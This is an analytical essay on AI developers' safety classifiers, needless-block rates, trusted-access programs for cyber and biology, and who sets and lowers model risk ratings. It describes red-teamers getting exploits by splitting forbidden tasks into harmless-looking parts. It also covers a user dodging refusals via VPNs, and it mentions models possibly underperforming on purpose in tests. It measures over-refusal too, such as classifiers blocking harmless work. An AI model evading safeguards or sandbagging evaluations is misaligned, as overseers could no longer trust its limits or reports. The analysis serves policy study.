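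The 85% is a relative change in the number of fallbacks. A false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Calculating it requires the number of harmless requests and a judgment about which blocked requests were harmless. An 85% fall could take the rate from 90% to 13.5%, or from 10% to 1.5%.

The number of fallbacks is also almost useless for learning about harmful requests that get through. Suppose users send 100,000 biology requests and 100 of them are harmful.

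| | Launch | After a gain in accuracy | After a mere loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 90,000 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 89,901 | 13,401 | 13,440 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 1 | 40 |

In both outcomes, fallbacks drop by 85% and needless blocks drop by nearly as much. The outcomes differ in the last row, for which Anthropic gave no figure. It said only that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

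The drop may show roughly how many of the original blocks were needless, depending on what the 85% measures. If 85% of all biology fallbacks disappeared while research topics stayed blocked, then most of the original fallbacks came from requests that Anthropic was later willing to answer. That share would be close to the 90% that some officials have estimated for government secrets, and it would be based on a count instead of an impression. But Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the share of original blocks that were needless remains unknown.

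### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and announced that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. The same announcement also describes the 60% as a drop in interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives, so the two reductions are different measures, although they could be nearly equal if most interventions were false positives.

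Part of the fall came from a policy change that let all Fable 5.1 users ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocked requests to write exploits or to search compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine because they seldom have the source code. Finding vulnerabilities was much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within three months Anthropic permitted some of the behavior that had led to the suspension.

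The 60% cut in interventions may be smaller when measured from Fable 5's launch, because Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably include the stricter classifier from the end of June. If that classifier had raised interventions by 50%, the cut would leave them only 40% below the launch level. The system card confirms that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but gives no number.

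It also reports that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. A wide margin can still result in fewer needless blocks if the classifier separates harmless requests from dangerous ones more clearly, because fewer harmless requests then fall within the margin.

Anthropic also estimated needless blocks more directly. It had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions in a sample of cybersecurity traffic from older models. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did. The result depends on which sessions the language model classified as defensive.

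The remaining blocks probably kept Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could complete on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. The two models differ only in their safeguards, though some of the gap may be chance. Users don't always recognize when safeguards are reducing performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in July many people thought Fable 5 had returned less intelligent, until an outside tester showed that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

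### What got through

For cybersecurity, Anthropic did publish evidence about missed requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful examples, meaning they missed essentially none. This doesn't show that the true miss rate is zero. If a classifier catches all of 1,000 examples, its miss rate for requests of that kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also choose requests that differ from the examples.

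Outside contractors tested that possibility. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible breaks. On review, one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into parts that looked defensive or educational. Four of these ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker model that Anthropic expected could have done comparable work alone. This is a form of the mosaic problem from government secrecy, since each piece was harmless enough to release. A classifier that blocked all such pieces would also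 block much ordinary programming.

These tests are good evidence that Fable 5.1's looser cybersecurity rules did not give attackers an easy way to carry out serious attacks. They provide much less evidence about biology, where an error could do more harm. Publishing detailed results on what the biology safeguards miss might help an attacker, but an overall miss rate on a confidential set of questions would reveal little.

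### Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing across three of its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust.

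If the successive figures are comparable, cybersecurity blocks fell to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of their level before September, and biology blocks fell to 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, of their level at launch. Both results are rough because Anthropic measured different products in different ways. Users may also have changed their habits. For example, a biologist who kept getting answers from Opus may have stopped asking Fable, which would reduce blocks without any improvement in the classifier.

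### A ratchet or a plan

The government withdrew its controls after 18 days, and Anthropic loosened its own safeguards in August, September and November. This sequence doesn't fit a strict one-way ratchet, in which restrictions rise and never fall. American secrecy labels, by contrast, often last for 25 years.

Anthropic's preferred explanation is that it released the model cautiously and then corrected the safeguards as planned. The best evidence for this is that it announced the direction of the changes on launch day, before most of the complaints. It also kept traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. This storage reduced users' privacy, and in September Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable without it.

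But the plan set no target for needless blocks and no deadline, so almost any later loosening would have been consistent with it. The plan also doesn't explain the stricter classifier in June, which Anthropic introduced in response to the Amazon report and the government's order. Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity safeguards in less than three weeks, on evidence it considered harmless, and took another two months to loosen them.

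Competition probably helped loosen the restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. One founder's remark is weak evidence, but an AI company that restricts too much can lose customers to a rival, unlike a government office that over-classifies. That gives the company a reason to loosen restrictions only if users can see them, which is another reason the hidden limits on AI development were a bad idea.

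It is also weaker for specialists, who are fewer than the people asking about lab results and make riskier requests. Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, authorized test attacks and most biology research. A virologist without special access who asked Fable for help with an experiment would have received an answer from Opus 4.8 in June and from Opus 5 in November.

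## Trusted access programs: lifting restrictions for vetted users

If Fable passes a virologist's questions to a weaker model, she can wait for Anthropic to loosen its rules for everyone or ask for an exception. Trusted access programs grant such exceptions. The developer checks who a user is and what the work is for, then lifts some restrictions for that user while keeping them for unvetted users.

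Governments do much the same with security clearances. Clearing an engineer to read the range of the Navy's sonar lets one more person see it and leaves the Secret label in place, whereas declassifying it would let anybody read it. Under Obama's order, the engineer must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that someone who already holds the information has decided that she requires it for her official work. An engineer with a Secret clearance who designs torpedoes may not need to know the sonar's range.

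Vetting can justify an exception because the same request is less likely to lead to harm when it comes from a vetted user. Suppose 1 in 500 people who ask for a certain virus protocol would misuse it. If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a needless block, the developer should answer only when the chance of misuse is below 1 in 1,000, so it should refuse them all. Suppose vetting then admits 90% of the honest applicants and 1% of the dangerous ones. Only about 1 in 45,000 of the people admitted is dangerous, so the developer can answer them. If vetting instead admitted 45% of the dangerous applicants, the figure would be about 1 in 1,000, right at the threshold, and vetting would have little benefit.

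Exceptions are a slow way to correct a bad rule. When Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards in August, people who wanted a lab result explained benefited without having to apply. A developer with an exception program may also feel less pressure to fix the rule, since it can tell the specialists who complain most to apply for an exception. Exceptions make more sense for answers that would help an attacker as much as an honest user, such as those that BioTIER reserves for verified scientists.

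### Cybersecurity: from chosen partners to three tiers

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Security teams that Anthropic had not picked could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a small software company published, gives the terms as of September. Anthropic stopped blocking basic penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) for one account, and only for the uses the applicant had described. It still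 blocked ransomware, mass data theft and the servers that attackers use to control hacked computers.

In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
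| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual must show a physical passport or other government ID and describe the security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A company must also give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team needs proof of a serious security program, such as a current certificate, and evidence of the testers' skill. Someone with authority over the systems must approve each test in advance. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. The two higher tiers also require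 employers to attest that they run background checks.

In an earlier version of the program's rules, Anthropic explained that Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for the models they already use.

The tiers roughly follow the need-to-know principle. An applicant for Specialized Access must list what the team can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic advises companies to give each tier only to the people whose work requires it. Approval covers a company's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems has to apply again. The principle is weaker on Team plans, where every user gets Defense Access, including those who do no security work.

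No tier permits extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data, or denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it fails. Anthropic also bans any request with a stated malicious intent, though this will catch only attackers careless enough to state it. All the biology safeguards stay on, much as clearance for one compartment on the ADEPT-50 gave no access to another.

Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data and let its staff review what automated monitors flag. For Mythos models, the default retention period is 30 days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its number of seats in one of the higher tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose access until it is back within the limit.

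A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the program's rules provide no appeal. Under the September terms, members could use a form to report blocks they thought were mistaken, for Anthropic's staff to review. People denied a government clearance have more protection. A 1995 presidential order entitles them to written reasons, as far as national security permits, and to an appeal before a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

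The program page gives no number of applicants, approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic rejects 5% of honest applicants or 50%. The waiting times suggest strong demand. In early October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days, but it later set the two-week target for Red Team Access and warned that reviews were taking even longer.

OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. When it opened in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could request access for a whole team. Liu enrolled in OpenAI's program and applied to Anthropic's, then called the two similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

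### Biology: by invitation, then by application

The biology programs are smaller, and less has been published about their terms. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. After the release of Fable 5.1 in September, R&D World described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only and limited to selected American organizations, but by November researchers could apply.

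Members get a Mythos model for research that Fable blocks. In August, Fable still blocked research in virology and toxicology. Data is stored for 30 days, as in cybersecurity. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't specify what applicants must prove, how long a decision takes, how many people have access, what stays blocked or whether anybody can appeal. It also doesn't explain how the company and the government divide the decision.

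Scientists outside the program may lose little or a great deal, depending on their field. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point difference would hardly matter to a physicist, but a virologist would lose much more because the safeguards block most of the work in that field.

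OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some honest researchers. An institution has to ask its account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers its biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. The models give members more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weapons or other acute risks, and OpenAI monitors for abuse. OpenAI's description of the program does not include a waiting time, membership figure or route of appeal.

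### One virologist, six doors

Suppose Inês runs a four-person virology lab at a small university in Portugal. She wants help designing a weakened virus for a vaccine, and both companies' ordinary models refuse.

In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 seats, with standard subscriptions free and larger ones at $15 a month. As the head of an academic lab, Inês qualifies once Anthropic has verified her, and she can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, so even after verifying that she ran a real lab, it would have given her a discount but no answer to her question.

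Project Glasswing and the two cybersecurity programs don't help her either. Even if she did some security work on the side and used her passport to get Defense Access, she would receive a Mythos model that still blocked her questions about viruses.

That leaves the two biology programs. Over the summer, she couldn't apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program because she didn't work for a selected American organization. She can now, but she doesn't know what evidence will count. OpenAI's program requires a service agreement, and her university doesn't have one, so she has no account representative to ask for the form.

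A freelance bug hunter in the same town could get an answer from Anthropic in two days. Being stricter with Inês makes sense, because a company can patch a software flaw after an attack but nobody can recall a released virus. That justifies checking her lab, training and project more thoroughly, but not making the check depend on whether her employer is already a customer.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes instead that research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them, while the developer screens the model's outputs and monitors how people use it. A small university could vouch for Inês as well as a famous one could, provided developers accepted its word, but an independent scientist would still have no institution to vouch for them.

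### The scientists Anthropic blocked

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases from late 2025 to mid-2026 in which it blocked researchers for using Claude in potentially dangerous biology (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). In May, a user with ties to a military research institute asked for help writing a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and better evade the immune system. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a computer's location. Other cases involved bird flu's adaptation to mammals, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and the automated design of toxic venom peptides.

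An identity check would have dealt with some of this. A user who disguised their location with a VPN would still need a matching passport, and a company that knows a user's real name can stop that person from coming back with a new email address. Checks on the employer would reveal a link to an army. In its cybersecurity program, Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because these organizations are more likely to pass on what they learn or use it for another purpose.

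The user was apparently a real researcher, so a passport and a letter from the institute could have confirmed everything in the application except what the research was for. Scientists sometimes make a virus more dangerous to learn which mutations to watch for, and an army has an ordinary interest in protecting soldiers from mosquito-borne disease, but a weapons program would also need funding.

Trying to get around the refusal looks worse than the affiliation, but it isn't conclusive. Honest scientists who run into needless refusals also try other models, and some people use a VPN because a service isn't available in their country. Five cases selected by Anthropic can't show how many of the users its monitors flag are harmless. The headline on Leong's article refers to attempts to build biological weapons, but the text leaves open whether the purpose was "scientific or nefarious".

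Anthropic found the May case because its biology classifier flagged what the user had asked for. If that user had already been vetted for trusted access, Anthropic might have relaxed the same classifier. Developers therefore have to keep monitoring members after admitting them and check their requests against the project they described. An approved vaccine researcher who starts asking how a virus evades vaccines may need to know for the project or may have changed plans, and someone who understands virology has to decide which.

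### Who can afford to be trusted

Critics can fairly object that these programs favor large institutions, especially American ones. The Life Sciences Verification Program started with US organizations, and the US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access. In the cybersecurity program, Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's government could force the applicant to hand over its access, which a laboratory cannot control.

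Applying is a greater burden for small firms because much of the work is the same whatever the applicant's size. If collecting the evidence for Red Team Access takes 40 hours, a company with 75 testers spends about half an hour per tester, while a firm with two spends 20 hours per tester. Anthropic lets small firms qualify by a separate route, with a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and one redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A skilled tester who works alone can't meet the two-tester requirement and is limited to Defense Access, which doesn't cover test attacks.

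The companies can reply that large institutions are easier to check and have more to lose from misconduct, and that starting with them is better than giving the model to nobody. Anthropic has also said it is working with the government to admit more organizations abroad. This is a reasonable defense of a program's first few months, but it weakens the longer the program runs, because scientists compete for grants and discoveries. Inês is worse off if a large laboratory gets a better model and she doesn't, even though nobody has taken anything away from her.

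### A company that judges its customers

Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with the checks that banks make on their customers. A bank verifies a customer's identity, learns what activity is normal for that customer, and examines high-risk customers more closely. But the law requires banks to do this and a regulator can fine them for doing it badly, while Anthropic wrote its program's rules and applies them itself.

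Anthropic also competes with some of the applicants it may have to vet. In October, its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described research partnerships with six organizations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. It also described Anthropic's own drug discovery programs, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A biotechnology company working on the same diseases would have to ask a competitor for access to the best model. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's product Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, while other companies can't yet apply to sell a product that lets customers prompt the unlocked model directly.

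None of this shows that Anthropic has treated a rival unfairly. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to approve people, because it charges Mythos 5.2 users $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send and $40 per million the model produces. Its commercial interest could make it too generous as easily as too strict. It also has knowledge an outsider would lack, because it operates the monitors and knows what its models can do.

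These are good reasons for letting the company make the first decision, but they don't explain why it should also make the final one. The panel that hears appeals over classified U.S. documents includes officials from agencies that didn't classify the document. A similar panel of biologists and security experts could review refusals without seeing a customer's stored conversations. The government takes part in the strictest reviews, but it is a poor substitute for such a panel because it has its own favorites and rivals.

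### Stored conversations and stolen accounts

Privacy is a particular problem for the people these programs serve. A virologist's questions may reveal a discovery before she can publish it. A red team's conversations may include unrepaired weaknesses in a power grid, which would give attackers a reason to steal the stored copies.

Anthropic used to turn away organizations that applied through an earlier form, the *Cyber Use Case*, if they had arranged for the company to store none of their data. It now lets members keep such an arrangement if they already had one for its Fable or Mythos models. It is also developing a system that would store conversations and run automated monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure. Both options are only for organizations, so independent researchers have to let Anthropic store their data.

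The case for keeping records is strong, because developers vet a person once and the account can change hands the next day. Without records, a developer couldn't distinguish a thief from the approved user. Anthropic also tries to make theft harder. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access allows digital keys that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. After that date, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys and require a login method that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password.

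Stronger login security can't stop an approved user from misusing the model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. A team of 75 would then have about a 0.75% chance of at least one case, and a team of 25 about 0.25%. Across 1,000 teams of 75, that would average seven or eight cases a year. Limiting seats therefore matters even when every applicant passes the same checks, and it gives a developer a reason to refuse a 76th tester who may be honest.

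## Risk ratings for whole models and who may lower them

Trusted access gives vetted users an exception to safeguards that the developer applies because it has rated the whole model as dangerous. Large AI companies make these ratings under voluntary safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that would pose a severe risk, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

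A model's rating depends on the most dangerous thing it can do, much as a document takes the classification of its most secret paragraph. The safeguards then apply to every use, so if a model might help with biological weapons, a classifier checks even conversations about tax returns. Most users never notice the classifier, since it blocks only a few subjects. The company also guards the weights, because a thief could run the model without the classifier.

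### GPT-2, released in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. It first published a version with 124 million weights, then one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

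By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Withholding the full model also protected less than before, because two graduate students had trained a copy that summer with an estimated $50,000 of computing. But other researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, and a propagandist who used it well would leave few traces.

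Many researchers called the original decision hype. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI itself described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had worked on the release, objected that although an early full release would probably have been fine, nobody could have known this in February 2019. He also thought the account put the burden of proof on people who worry about a model, which he considered dangerous for more advanced systems.

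### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead put the burden of proof on those who wanted the lower rating. The version then in force sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. A model could stay at ASL-2 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

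Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for that level, though it had not determined that it had. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the ratio was about 1.7, and Anthropic left that model at ASL-2. The trial was small, and someone with a good written plan would still have much to do to acquire a weapon.

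Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers aimed at weapons questions and more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its network. The company called the step precautionary and provisional.

A "cannot rule out" standard can change whether a model gets safeguards. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold. A rule that requires safeguards only when a crossing is more likely than not would leave the model without them, while a rule that requires them whenever the chance is at least 1% would apply them. The second rule makes sense when a mistake could kill many people, but it also means that a label can stay in place simply because the tests are poor.

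Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Reaching that conclusion would require tests that can detect the ability. Suppose a trial would reveal the ability 80% of the time in a model that has it, and never in one that doesn't. If there is initially a 10% chance that the model has the ability, one trial that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 2%, and a second lowers it to about 0.4%. But the 0.4% figure holds only if the two trials are independent. If both use the same weak prompts, both can miss the ability, and a model might also underperform on purpose.

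For biology, the best evidence would come from novices doing real laboratory work, some with the model and some without it. Such trials are slow, and Anthropic replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 in less than three months, so proof that the older model was harmless would have helped few people.

Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2 that October, so not every later model got the ASL-3 label. But the company now commits to keeping protections at least as robust as those of ASL-3 for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic can still change the specific measures, as it did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, but the ASL-3 level of protection, which it first adopted provisionally, is now the minimum for such models.

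### The "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two ratings. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

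GPT-6 Astra's rating was uncertain at first, as Opus 4's had been. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in the model. By September 1 the company had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

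Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company that tests AI models, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Unknown flaws in real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Unknown flaws in real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Unknown flaws in real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attacks, from planning to recovery from failures | 27% | 59% |

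The UK AI Security Institute added stronger evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). Both models broke into a simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute concluded the result supported the Critical rating for both models.

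The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. These conditions matter a good deal for predicting a real attack but less for the rating, which concerns what a model can do with the right tools and access. The extra access still makes the result a little less impressive. A test on one network can't show an ability across "many" systems, and neither model in Irregular's comparison solved an elite challenge. But Irregular tested real software and hardware, so each set of results covers some of what the other leaves out. The institute published its results three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to affect that decision.

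More failed tests would not be enough to lower this rating, because the model has already succeeded. A critic would have to show that the successes were artifacts, for example because the flaws were already known. Astra's fixed weights won't lose the ability, but the systems it might attack will change. If defenders use similar models to repair their software, a model that could break into well-protected systems in 2026 may fail against those of 2028. That would be a good reason to review the rating.

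In the meantime, the rating has drawbacks. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced security work to a group of testers. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

### Who decides

All three leading companies decide the risk ratings of their own models. Anthropic's current rules are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's rules date from April 2025, though it was rewriting them in August 2026. Google DeepMind's are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

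| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by a group of safety leaders | An internal governance body |
| On what evidence | Tests of the model, its safeguards and an overall argument about risk | Tests against the two thresholds and a review of safeguards | Early-warning tests, a wider risk assessment and a written safety case |
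| When they look again | In a Risk Report every three to six months | When new data appears | Before broad deployment |

OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, and new data can reopen an assessment. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, describes the approval of a safety case at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2025) says the wider assessment ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. A critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new section on governance thin and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

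Anthropic's policy has no separate procedure for lowering a rating. The two officers who can raise a rating can apparently also lower it by concluding in the next Risk Report that the model is less dangerous than they thought. They must tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, but they normally don't need approval from either. They do need it when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Changing the policy itself always requires a board vote, so rewriting a threshold takes more people's consent than deciding that a model falls below it.

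The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, which is a lot of power for one employee. Staff can report violations to at least one executive who doesn't answer to that officer, and the board receives a summary every quarter.

Anthropic's rating for a model stays in place until somebody changes it, whereas a secret American record is normally declassified after 25 years unless somebody acts to prevent it. Automatic expiry would be riskier for models than for records, because a model's abilities stay the same while old weapons plans often lose their value. Anthropic must at least restate its reasons for a rating in its regular Risk Reports.

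Outsiders learn most from Anthropic, which publishes these reports with some passages removed. Outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, receive a nearly complete copy. Anthropic is required to use them only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public copy omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't change a rating.

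### A threshold crossed by forecast

An early outside review of this kind pointed towards a stricter rating. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' policies, also examined Anthropic's August report on the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

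Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, whether that doubling is observed or expected, and the pace seems likely to accelerate further. On November 9 it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, it announced in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

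This is stricter than "cannot rule out", because Anthropic acted on an ability it did not yet see in any current model. Earlier, in February, Anthropic (2026) had found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it wanted. It did not raise the rating, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage, much as the higher rating would have required.

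### What companies have loosened

The three companies have loosened the rules that define what a rating means, but none appears to have lowered the published rating of a released model.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests at least every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | At the level first chosen, the ability did not need ASL-3 |
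| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections | A rival's release can change the overall risk |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a rated risk | Usage rules and investigations can deal with it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Attackers are likelier to get round the safeguards than to steal the model |
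| February 2026 | Anthropic | No promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals do | A company that paused alone would let the least careful set the pace |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Progress that is constant or slowing does not meet the threshold for automated AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all with regular clearance | Some of the contents are too sensitive |

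Some of these changes corrected rules that were too rigid, but others came at convenient moments. The change on insiders took effect eight days before Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard. An employee who can copy the weights is a serious threat to any company. Anthropic's reason for the change is sound for biological weapons, where the main worry is a large number of users, but weaker for a model that a foreign government would want to steal.

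*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked that change to commercial pressure and noted accusations that OpenAI had lowered its standards. Under OpenAI's conditions, the company would have to announce any adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

The argument from rivals has some logic, because a restriction prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, as with information that is already public. But each company's release then gives the next company a reason to relax its own rules. Even if each company stayed slightly more protective than the last competitor to loosen its rules, safeguards could still weaken across the industry.

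*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, raised a similar concern that other companies would use the February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account. Even so, it preferred that a company be honest about its limits rather than make promises it would not keep.

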